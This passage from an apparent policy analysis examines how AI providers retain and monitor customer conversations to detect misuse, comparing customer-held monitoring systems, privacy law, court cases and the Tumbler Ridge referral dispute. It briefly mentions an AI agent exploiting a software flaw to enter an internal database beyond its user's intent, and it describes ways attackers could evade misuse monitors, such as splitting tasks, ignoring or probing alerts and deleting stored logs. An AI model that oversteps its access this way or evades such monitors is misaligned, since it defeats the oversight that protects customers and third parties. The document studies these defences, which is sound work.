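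Re-analysing past traffic works better with a much longer retention period than Anthropic chose. If Anthropic had kept the contractors' chats for only 30 days, it could have checked about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges, assuming steady traffic. Nobody has proposed keeping zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers' text for a year for this purpose, and the exposure would be very large.

A provider could also keep different records for different lengths of time, such as all text for a week, summaries for a month and scores for a year. It could then detect attacks that the summaries or scores reveal without keeping the text for as long. Khilar's monitor for model copying, for example, needs about a month of history, but that history can consist of topic summaries.

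### Who holds the data

OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced systems that let the customer hold the text, so neither now treats storage by the provider as essential for every customer. Even under the June rule, retained data from Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud stayed in those companies' clouds. Whether the provider needs to store the text is still disputed, because no single customer has the whole record of an attack spread over several customers, and a customer who is the attacker can't be trusted to act on an alert. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that moving a mandatory copy doesn't restore zero data retention, because the copy still has to exist.

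### What the temporary waiver implies

Anthropic applied its strict data retention rule for 12 weeks before it again offered eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR), and Fable 5 was offline for part of that time. In November it extended the ZDR offer to Fable 5.2. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. By then the ZDR offer had been available for about 12 weeks.

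Anthropic suspended the retention requirement for months, which is hard to reconcile with a literal claim that it couldn't run Fable safely without storing every customer's text. The waiver suggests that the company regards retention as a way to reduce risk, and that it will accept more risk from some customers for a limited time.

The most charitable reading is that Anthropic chose those customers well. Suppose eligible organisations send 30% of the traffic but account for only 1% of the campaigns, and joint analysis finds half of all campaigns. Exempting these organisations would lower the share found from 50% to 49.5%, while exempting a random 30% of campaigns would lower it to 35%. Retaining prompts and outputs could then be important for the service as a whole but make little difference for a known bank.

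The waiver's terms fit this reading. It covers a customer's own internal business applications, although some products built on Claude can offer it to their eligible business customers. Real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the waiver. When it made the offer, Anthropic had also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. Commercial pressure was clearly part of the decision, but Anthropic could have responded to its customers and still judged the added risk to be small.

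Anthropic says it may withdraw the waiver in response to misuse, but under ZDR it can learn of misuse only from real-time classifiers, the results and account data it still keeps, or someone outside the company. It wouldn't withdraw the waiver over a decomposed attack that none of these revealed. The waiver is also least reassuring about stolen keys, because a bank's good reputation is no evidence about a thief using its account. During the waiver, detecting that thief depends more on the bank's own monitoring.

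## Monitoring data that the customer holds

OpenAI and Anthropic have each designed a system that lets automated software read a customer's requests together while the customer controls the stored text. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and opened a public beta for eligible customers on 23 November. Both companies describe their systems as compatible with zero data retention (ZDR), but a copy of the text exists for as long as it is needed for monitoring, so whether the description is fair depends on what "retention" means.

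### Four questions behind "retention"

People use the word for four separate things:

- where the text is stored
- who holds the keys that decrypt it
- which software may read it
- which people may read it

A provider can change one of these without changing the others. Under ordinary ZDR, the provider's software reads each request to answer it and keeps no text afterwards. Under the 30-day rule that Anthropic introduced in June, its software could read all the stored text and a few approved employees could read some of it. Anthropic also lets eligible organisations add customer-managed keys, which are encryption keys that the customer controls. These change who can decrypt the text but not where it is stored.

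Customer-managed keys usually work in two layers. The storage system encrypts each file with a separate data key, then encrypts that key with a master key held in the customer's key-management service. Software that needs the file must request the data key from this service. The customer can log every request and refuse future ones by withdrawing permission, but can't undo earlier reading or use the keys to control what the software does with text it has already decrypted.

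Withdrawing permission also stops the monitoring, so a provider that relies on it needs a rule for this case, such as suspending access to the model until the customer restores the key. Neither company stated such a rule when it announced its system.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) separates some of the four questions in the settings of Bedrock, its service for using other companies' models. AWS's *Data retention* describes one mode in which AWS stores nothing, another in which it may store text for safety checks, and a third in which its staff may also read the text. The model's developer doesn't receive the text in any of these modes. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 normally require the third mode, so a customer that accepts storage but not human readers can't use them unless it qualifies for Anthropic's temporary waiver.

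The amount of stored text can also vary. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags for OpenAI's proprietary models, for up to 30 days. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, it keeps all traffic. Keeping only flagged traffic exposes much less of a customer's work but can miss a task split across many prompts.

### One suspicious pattern in OpenAI's system

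Suppose the person in OpenAI's example, who asks about a software weakness in one conversation and remote access in another, works at a bank that uses OpenAI's models under ZDR.

With Private Safety Processing, both conversations stay on infrastructure that the bank controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys that the bank controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. In either version, automated systems analyse the two conversations together and may detect preparation for an attack.

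The bank then receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only a safety signal, a short message giving the category and severity of the suspected misuse. OpenAI's staff can't open the conversations, even after a flag. The bank's staff can compare the alert with their own records and may find that their colleague was testing the bank's software with permission.

OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. It hasn't published the severity at which it would act or what it would do first. The bank can appeal a decision by sharing relevant material. The arrangement protects privacy well until the bank needs to defend itself. If the material that would clear the employee is legally privileged, the bank may have to choose between losing access and disclosing something it has promised to keep confidential.

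Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in August that the customer holds the case and the vendor holds the alert. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports his view that ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer but doesn't remove it. He also warned businesses not to mistake the system for a forensic record. An alert can help the bank work out where to look, but the bank can find out what happened only if it has kept enough information.

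The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* names Microsoft and Databricks among the early customers, citing Bloomberg. Axios reported that OpenAI planned a broader rollout and a technical white paper for September. Neither seems to have appeared publicly by early December, though OpenAI may have extended the test privately. Almost everything known about the design therefore comes from the August post and a press briefing.

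### The same pattern in Anthropic's system

Now suppose the bank uses Claude with EFS. The system puts both conversations in the bank's own cloud storage, and Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated monitoring then reads what Anthropic calls a "rolling window" of traffic. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives its length as 30 days, the same as under the June rule.

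The monitoring checks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. It can also reveal an agent that goes beyond its user's intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. A business would want to know about such an agent even if nobody meant harm.

If the two conversations look suspicious together, the system creates a "Safety Case", Anthropic's term for a record of one suspected problem. In engineering, the term normally means a structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate. The bank's security team can retrieve the Safety Case from the bank's storage or through an API (an interface for other software). The team can also send it to the central system where it collects security alerts.

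A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. Many people in a large company may have access to its central alert system, so leaving out the text keeps an alert from spreading details of, for example, a confidential merger. Someone cleared to read the conversations has to look them up in the bank's storage. *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) states that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and then reports back to Anthropic.

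Anthropic's design is much less clear than OpenAI's about enforcement and appeal. In its September announcement, Anthropic wrote that flags go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there". It didn't say whether it would receive its own copy of a flag, what the customer's report must contain, or how a customer could contest a decision based on one. If Anthropic learns of a case only from the customer's report, an honest customer has little need to appeal, because the customer makes the first judgement.

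Wells Fargo, one of the banks that Anthropic consulted, summarised the arrangement in the announcement: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." But on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and the data stays within its environment. A bank that uses Claude through Bedrock must therefore trust AWS to operate the monitoring, as well as trusting Anthropic's design.

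Anthropic offered customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options. A customer might accept Anthropic's storage but want its own keys. None of the options changes the model's behaviour, price or rate limits.

The table compares the two systems as OpenAI, Anthropic and Pogorelec describe them, with further details from AWS and The Next Web.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
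|---|---|---|
| Status | Preview with early customers in August | Public beta since 23 November |
| Storage | Customer's infrastructure, with storage at OpenAI in development | Customer's own Amazon or Google cloud storage, with Microsoft's to follow |
| Keys | Customer controls the keys if OpenAI stores the text | Customer can use its own keys |
| What the provider learns | Category and severity of each alert | What the customer reports back; Anthropic hasn't said whether it also receives the flag |
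| Who reviews | Customer investigates, OpenAI decides on enforcement | Customer's security team |
| Platforms | Eligible business and API customers, not consumer ChatGPT | Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow |
| Costs | No published price | No charge from Anthropic; customer pays its cloud provider for storage and access |
| Child-abuse images | OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review and reporting, even under ZDR | AWS may store and review flagged images on Bedrock; Anthropic didn't address them in its announcement |

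Other features can also leave copies outside these arrangements. For example, under its existing ZDR terms, Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them. A bank could easily overlook this if it takes "zero data retention" to cover everything it sends to Claude.

According to AWS, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR for internal work until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS plans to keep all their traffic on these models for up to 30 days for automated analysis. EFS is meant to let customers hold this data themselves.

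### Who pays for the review

Storing the text is cheap compared with reviewing the alerts. Suppose a bank runs a million sessions a month and an average session contains 50,000 words, or about 300 kilobytes. A month of text then takes up about 300 gigabytes. If the cloud provider charged $0.09 per gigabyte read, reading it all once would cost $27, and reading it all every day for 30 days would cost about $810.

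At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same sessions would produce 1,000 mistaken alerts a month. If each took 15 minutes to clear, the bank would spend 250 hours a month on them, the work of more than one and a half full-time employees. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* makes this point to regulated firms, which now have to staff the alert queue themselves.

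Many large banks would gladly accept this burden, since they already monitor their own staff. A bank can also check things that Anthropic's reviewers would not know, such as whether an employee belongs to its security team or was on holiday when the requests arrived. This makes many false alarms much easier to clear and helps answer some questions about permission that nobody can answer from the text alone.

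A small company has the same problem and far fewer people to handle it. If nobody there has time to read the alerts, customer review may be worse for safety than provider review, and no better for the people whose accounts are flagged.

### When the customer is the attacker

Customer review works badly if the customer is the one misusing the model. An attacker who receives an alert can ignore it, report it as a false alarm, or use it to learn what the monitoring detects. They could learn more from a full alert than from the visible rejections that helped attackers defeat image-classifier defences.

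OpenAI's design partly addresses this case because OpenAI itself receives the category and severity, so it can act without the customer's agreement. Anthropic's announcement describes no equivalent. Anthropic could still count real-time flags from a customer that tried best-of-N jailbreaking. But if a customer split a task into pieces that raised no flags, only monitoring of the stored text would be likely to detect the misuse, and the resulting Safety Case would go to that same customer.

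Anthropic relies partly on choosing its customers carefully. According to *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, organisations apply through a form, and applying doesn't guarantee access. Vetting should keep out most front companies, and a large regulated bank is very unlikely to run an espionage campaign. Vetting is less useful against a customer that changes its behaviour after passing the check, or one whose management doesn't know what a small department is doing.

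An attacker who controls the storage might also delete or alter conversations before the monitoring system reads them. The provider could detect this by keeping a one-way hash of each request, a short code that changes completely if the text is altered. At 32 bytes each, hashes for 10 million requests would take up only 320 megabytes. The monitoring system could recompute the hashes from the stored text and report any requests that were missing or altered. Neither company has said whether it does this.

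### When someone misuses the customer's credentials

Both designs work best against a thief or a dishonest employee, because the customer is then a victim and wants to know about the misuse. Anthropic lists stolen and leaked credentials among the things EFS looks for. A thief's requests may each look ordinary, but software that reads them together can detect that they differ from the account's usual work. With OpenAI's system, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI can also restrict the account if the customer responds slowly.

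The remaining weakness is that the thief may also be able to reach the storage. An intruder who controlled the victim's cloud systems, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did, could delete the conversations, read the Safety Cases or revoke the monitoring system's access to the keys. None of this would affect a copy on the provider's servers.

The customer can reduce the risk by keeping the text in a separate cloud account, with different administrators and a setting that prevents anyone from deleting records early. It should also send alerts to people outside the team that manages the AI accounts, in case the dishonest employee is in that team. These are ordinary precautions for security logs, but they matter more here because the storage may hold a month of a bank's most sensitive questions, which would be valuable even to a thief without access to Claude.

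### When one campaign spans several customers

Suppose an attacker has stolen keys from five companies and sends eight related requests through each. The monitoring raises an alarm when it finds ten related requests. If one provider held all the text, its monitor could find all 40. But each company's storage contains only eight, so none of the five raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold to eight would catch this attack but also produce more false alarms at every customer.

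When no request has passed the alert threshold, there are no alerts to combine, so customers would have to share weaker information about the requests, such as suspicion scores or embeddings. Scores alone wouldn't show that the requests belonged together. Embeddings could, but they can reveal much of a short prompt, so sharing them would give up some of the privacy customers gained by keeping the text.

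A cryptographic method called private set intersection could help with some campaigns. It lets several parties find the items their lists have in common without revealing the rest. The companies could discover that all five accounts shared a network address, or that an identical template appeared in each. The method is much harder to apply to reworded prompts or the pieces of a decomposed task, because those don't match exactly.

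Neither company has explained how its system would handle this case. Anthropic says it stores data because it needs to correlate it "across time and accounts", and OpenAI lists coordination between accounts among the risks. But one company can have many accounts, so both statements could describe analysis within a single customer. The cloud arrangements divide the record further. If an attacker used one key on Bedrock and another on Google Cloud, two companies would run the monitoring, each within its own environment.

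The providers can still compare account details, payment records and real-time classifier results across customers without reading any stored text. Such comparisons would probably miss a careful attacker who used a different network address for each account and kept every request within policy.

### When the customer ignores an alert

OpenAI can act on its own signal if a customer doesn't respond, but the signal contains very little information. If only about 1% of flags were correct, as in the earlier example of staged review, and OpenAI suspended an account after every flag, about 99 in 100 suspensions would be mistakes, perhaps including some at hospitals. If it waited for the customer's explanation, a real attack could continue. Repeated or severe signals would justify action better than a single one, and a gradual response, such as stricter refusals, would do less harm than a suspension.

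Anthropic expects customers to report back, but its announcement gives no deadline and no consequence for not reporting. AWS has a rule for all Bedrock customers that could fill part of this gap. When its abuse detection finds a possible violation, AWS may email the customer for information and may suspend a customer that doesn't respond. AWS hasn't said how this rule applies to Safety Cases.

A provider could respond when a customer ignores alerts, without learning much about the customer's work. The system could report only that a case existed and whether the customer had closed it within, say, three days. The provider could then contact customers with overdue cases and restrict those that never answered. This wouldn't catch a customer that closed every case without reading it, but the provider could occasionally send harmless requests that should trigger an alert, to test whether anyone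 was reviewing the cases.

### Whether the provider can still reach the text

The DeepLearning.AI article raises a more basic objection to both systems. Even if a company's employees can't see the text, its systems may be able to. To scan the text, the company's own software has to decrypt and read it, wherever it is stored. The company decides what this software looks for and reports, and neither company has disclosed its exact criteria. If a company widened its criteria from cyberattacks to another subject, the customer might not know.

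The provider's software can read the text under ordinary ZDR too, but a 30-day store lets it do so for longer. If the provider changes the software today, the change affects only new requests under ZDR, whereas with a 30-day store it can also reach conversations from last month, which the customer sent when different rules applied. CX Today quotes Anthropic's claim that EFS provides "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". That claim goes too far, even if EFS protects the text very well.

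Access controls offer partial protection. Under EFS, the customer can decide who opens the storage, log each time it is read, and cut off the monitoring. This protects well against a curious Anthropic employee, who would need the customer's permission to get in, but less well against the monitoring software itself. The software is supposed to read everything, so the log would look the same whether the software only scanned the conversations or also copied them.

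### Hardware isolation and remote attestation

Confidential computing is a way to protect data from the operator of a computer while software is using it. The processor sets aside an isolated area of memory and encrypts its contents, so that neither the machine's administrators nor its operating system can read them. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which software is running in that area before trusting it with data. Applied to monitoring, it could work like this:

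1. The provider loads the monitoring software into the isolated area.
2. The processor computes a hash of the software and signs it with a secret key that belongs to the chip.
3. The customer's key-management service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version the customer has approved.
4. If they match, the service releases the decryption key to the isolated area and nowhere else.

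If the provider changed even one line of the software, the hash would change and the service would withhold the key, so the provider could no longer secretly widen the search. This addresses the objection much better than an access log does, because the customer controls which program reads the text as well as when.

The hash identifies the program but doesn't show that it behaves well. Someone still has to inspect the program, but a provider may not want every customer to read its detection rules, because attackers could use them to avoid detection. An independent auditor could inspect the software and publish the hash of the approved version. Customers would then have to trust the auditor and the chip's manufacturer, even though researchers have extracted secrets from several kinds of isolated hardware.

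Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access to users' data. The team builds such infrastructure. The talk also covers unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are a problem for misuse detection. If a provider revised its monitoring every week to keep up with new attacks, someone would have to inspect and approve 52 versions a year, and customers would have an older detector during every delay.

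Neither company has documented using confidential computing or remote attestation in these two systems. Tetali's abstract doesn't connect the methods to Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's August post describes customer-controlled keys but doesn't mention isolated hardware, and neither does Anthropic's September announcement. Anthropic published a technical white paper on the security of its June retention rule, but it concerned data that Anthropic itself held. When the DeepLearning.AI article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit. Gogia considered OpenAI's architecture entirely feasible but thought verifying it would be the hard part.

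A simpler protection would limit what can leave the monitoring system. If each alert could contain only one of 16 categories and one of four severity levels, it would carry at most 6 bits of information. Software designed to leak text would need about 167 alerts to send out a 1,000-bit passage, and a customer that received a copy of every alert would notice them. The timing of the alerts could carry a little more information. This protection works only if the software runs where the customer controls every outgoing connection. Anthropic's Sholto Douglas has described the monitoring as "automated systems we provide to you", which could mean software that runs in such a place. But Pogorelec refers to "provider-side access" by automated systems, which suggests that the text leaves the customer's storage each time the monitoring reads it.

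## The ethics and law of keeping conversations for safety

Most of the text in a safety log comes from people who have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example, where 100 of 10 million sessions are malicious, the provider would keep 99,999 harmless sessions for every malicious one. Whether this is justified depends on proportionality. A proportionate measure has a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it, intrudes on people no more than necessary, and does more good than harm.

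The ratio alone doesn't show whether keeping conversations is justified. Most passengers accept that airport staff search everyone's luggage to find very few weapons. But that search ends when the passenger gets the bag back, whereas other people can read, steal or demand a stored conversation for as long as it exists.

### The case for keeping conversations

Anthropic has made the fullest case for retention, arguing mainly that it protects third parties. Organisations attacked through Claude can't protect themselves by choosing a different provider, and they have privacy interests too. The criminal in the 2025 extortion case stole data from healthcare providers, so detecting such people protects patients' privacy as well as companies' money.

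Retention can also protect the customer, since it helps Anthropic notice when a thief is using that customer's stolen credentials.

The third argument is that context prevents false accusations. A single request from a penetration tester may look worse than the whole project does. OpenAI opposes making customers hand over their text, but it agrees that broader context is increasingly important for distinguishing legitimate activity from misuse. This argument is strongest for people already under suspicion. For everyone else, storing more text also raises the chance of a false match with a stranger's requests.

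All three arguments depend on how much the stored text adds. If real-time classifiers and derived records, such as scores and embeddings, would stop eight of ten serious attacks, and keeping the full text would stop a ninth, the provider has to justify the whole log by that one extra attack. Neither company has published a figure for how many more attacks keeping the full text would stop.

### The case against

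The oldest objection is to surveillance of people who aren't suspected of anything. In 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecommunications companies keep records of everyone's calls and messages, though not their content, for six months to two years. The court did so partly because the directive covered people with no connection to serious crime. The ruling concerned a duty imposed by law, so it doesn't decide whether a company may keep a log of its own service, but much the same objection applies to logging every user's conversations.

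People may also stop asking about sensitive subjects if they think someone could read their questions. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. A company's safety log may worry people less than a spy agency does, but people also tell chatbots things they would not type into an encyclopedia.

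A third objection, which OpenAI and many business customers emphasise, is that the text often concerns people who never used the model. A hospital's prompts may describe patients, and a law firm's may describe its clients' opponents. OpenAI argues that mandatory retention can conflict with organisations' commitments to the people they serve. Those people usually don't know the log exists, so they can't object to it.

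*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. CX Today reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the model.

### Applying the GDPR to a 30-day log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, including someone a user merely mentions. It sets no fixed period for keeping safety logs, so a provider that keeps them for 30 days has to justify that period under general principles.

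Legal duties depend largely on who counts as the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. When a hospital sends patient notes to a model, the hospital is normally the controller, and the provider is a "processor" that acts on its instructions. If the provider keeps the notes to look for misuse on its own initiative, it probably becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis. The hospital must also establish that it may pass on the notes for this new purpose.

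Purpose limitation means a company must collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and can't reuse it for incompatible ones. Anthropic keeps the text "to support our safety work", which is rather broad. It could cover searching for a state-sponsored spy and for a competitor that copies the model, although the second search also protects Anthropic's business. Anthropic would follow the principle more closely if it published a list of the harms for which it may search the log.

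Data minimisation means that a provider may keep only the data it needs for its stated purpose. It can detect some attacks from scores and fingerprints alone, so if it keeps all the text, it has to explain why a smaller record wouldn't be enough. It could also mask names and phone numbers, since a cyberattack split across prompts is usually still recognisable after "Maria Keller" becomes "Person 1". Masking can hide the identity of a victim the provider needs to warn, but the provider could store the real names separately under stricter access rules.

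Storage limitation concerns how long the company keeps data that identifies people. The exceptions to the standard 30 days may matter more here than the 30 days themselves. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that Anthropic's general policy allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years, and Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, an older statement, gives seven years for classifier scores. If a provider handled 10 million harmless sessions a month, wrongly flagged 0.1% of them and kept the flagged text for two years, it would eventually hold about 240,000 harmless sessions for far longer than the standard period. Deleting the text as soon as a reviewer clears the flag would avoid most of this.

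The most plausible legal basis is "legitimate interests". The provider must have a genuine interest, the log must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people in the log, especially children, must not outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble recognises fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, which helps the provider considerably. Consent would be a poor alternative because an attacker could refuse it. Users have a right to object, but the provider can continue if it has compelling grounds.

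Sensitive data poses the most difficult legal problem. The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual life. A provider that relies on a legitimate interest to process this information also needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. No exception covers AI safety in general, yet any large log of conversations will contain sensitive information. A 30-day log with narrow purposes and masked names might well pass the legitimate-interests test and still lack the exception it needs.

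### What Canadian regulators decided about stored chats

In May 2026 Canada's federal privacy commissioner and his counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published joint findings on how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the regulators accepted that training on users' chats was proportionate, partly because OpenAI had first filtered out some personal information. But the federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, because the chats could contain sensitive details and many users didn't expect OpenAI to train on them or human trainers to read them.

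A safety log has a different purpose from training, so these findings don't apply to it directly, but the reasoning about filtering and expectations is still relevant. A provider would be in a stronger position if it told people before their first message that it keeps conversations for 30 days and that staff may read flagged ones. The regulators also criticised OpenAI for launching ChatGPT without rules for deleting data. OpenAI has since adopted formal retention schedules, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT*.

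### Courts, buyers and intruders

A court can order a company to keep text that it promised to delete after 30 days. In 2025, the court hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to stop deleting ChatGPT conversations, including those that users had erased themselves. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said that the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), whose data it had never kept. If a court suspended deletion for five months, a 30-day log would grow to six months of text.

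The newspapers then asked for the conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in November to hand over 20 million anonymised logs, according to *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). She found that OpenAI hadn't explained how this endangered users' privacy, given a protective order that restricts use of the evidence. She refused to reconsider in December, and another judge upheld her rulings in January, according to *OpenAI Can’t Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms* (Mealey's, 2026). The safeguards are substantial, but removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, since someone who mentions their job, their town and a rare illness may still be easy to identify.

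A court can also make conversations public. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. Victims' families, survivors and the provincial government have sued OpenAI in California, where the company asked the court to keep all her chat logs sealed.

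On 3 December the judge refused because OpenAI hadn't shown compelling reasons that outweighed public access, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She set the release for 8 December, with narrow redactions, and held back the conversations about weapons and explosives. She also found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts disclosure of electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. If other courts take the same view, people's chats may have weaker legal protection than their emails.

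The same logs may help the families find out how ChatGPT responded to the shooter. British Columbia's privacy commissioner also wants information about those interactions and has ordered OpenAI to provide documents for an investigation. CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company has asked a court to review the order. Deleting conversations quickly protects users, but it can also destroy evidence about the provider's conduct.

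Moving the text to the customer's storage might not keep it out of such cases. In US civil suits, a party must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". A provider whose monitoring software can read the text might have to argue that it doesn't control the text, and the other side could demand it from the customer anyway. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how it would handle this.

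A company can also sell the conversations it stores. The DNA-testing company 23andMe sold its customers' genetic data after filing for bankruptcy in March 2025. In June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop it from selling the data without each customer's explicit consent, but a bankruptcy judge approved the $305 million sale to a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki. A bankrupt AI company could likewise try to sell any conversations it hadn't deleted, though it would have far fewer to sell if it deleted them after 30 days.

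A simple mistake can also expose stored conversations to intruders. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it, but anyone who had found it earlier could have copied the chats.

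### Notice, reasons and appeal

A provider that restricts an account because of a flag owes the user notice, a reason and a way to appeal. When software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the GDPR gives the person affected a right to contest it and to have a human review it. This right might apply when a small business loses API access it depends on, but probably not when someone loses a chatbot for a day.

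The reason a provider gives for flagging a user has to be specific enough for the user to answer. A wrongly flagged engineer who is told "suspected offensive cyber activity in three sessions between 4 and 9 May" can produce the contract for that work, but one who is told only "violation of our usage policy" has nothing specific to respond to. An attacker could learn very little about the detection rule from the more specific reason. Immediate notice could still warn an attacker during an investigation, so a provider may reasonably delay it for a fixed period.

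If a reviewer clears a flagged conversation, the user may never learn that a stranger read it. Anthropic offers "access transparency audit logs" to eligible organisations, but an individual would have at least as much reason to want one.

Warning a victim is usually easier to justify than reporting a user. If someone is using a key stolen from a bank, the provider can tell the bank at once, since the account belongs to the bank. If a conversation reveals an intrusion into another company, the provider can often send that company the technical details without naming the user. Going to the police is more serious because it exposes a named person to the state based on what they wrote.

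### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI and its critics agree on the basic sequence of events. CIPPIC, a Canadian policy clinic, writes that automated systems flagged conversations describing gun violence scenarios. OpenAI's staff investigated and banned the account in June 2025. They also considered referring the case to the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

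OpenAI says the activity didn't meet its threshold for a referral, which it described as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Seek Your Sounds also reports that the company is concerned that over-enforcement can cause distress, for example when police arrive at someone's home.

The dispute is about what the reviewers advised. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm for the plaintiffs, states that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports the plaintiffs' claim that two reviewers believed the threat was credible and recommended telling the Canadian authorities. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, British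 Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that the company's leadership rejected such advice. No court has yet tested these claims.

She got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police named her (CFJC Today, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026). OpenAI's systems for stopping banned users from returning had failed to link the two accounts.

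The company's contact with the authorities after the shooting also drew criticism. The provincial government says that OpenAI didn't mention the account when it met provincial officials the next day, in a meeting arranged earlier. A day later OpenAI asked for contact details for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Canada's federal police. By 26 February it said that its revised policy would have led to a referral, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

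The province argues that one call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. Nobody can know that, but OpenAI had the text, an automated flag and human reviewers more than seven months beforehand. A longer retention window wouldn't have helped with the first account. OpenAI needed a better rule for acting on the flag and a way to recognise the same person when she came back. Retention is proportionate only if it does some good, and how much it does depends heavily on what the provider does after a flag.

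### When to call the police

A rough calculation shows why the threshold is difficult to set. Let p be the probability that a flagged person will carry out an attack. Suppose that a police visit to a harmless person does 1 unit of harm, that an attack does 1,000 units, and that a visit to a real attacker prevents the attack one time in five. A referral then does more good than harm if:

p × 1,000 × 0.2 > (1 − p) × 1

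This holds when p is above about 0.5%. At that threshold, 199 of every 200 people the police visited would never have attacked anyone. If a visit did 20 units of harm, perhaps because the person was in a mental-health crisis or had good reason to fear the police, the threshold would rise to about 9%.

People will reasonably choose different numbers, but the calculation still suggests that providers shouldn't always require a threat to be imminent before reporting it, because a moderately likely attack months away can be serious enough. It also suggests that they should look for responses that do less harm than an unannounced police visit, such as contacting a crisis service. The case for a police referral is stronger when a user has threatened a particular person, because the police can also protect that person.

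The law on this is unsettled. McIntyre reports that Mark Stacey, a plaintiff whose wife was killed at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. It has asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. Even for therapists, California law limits the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

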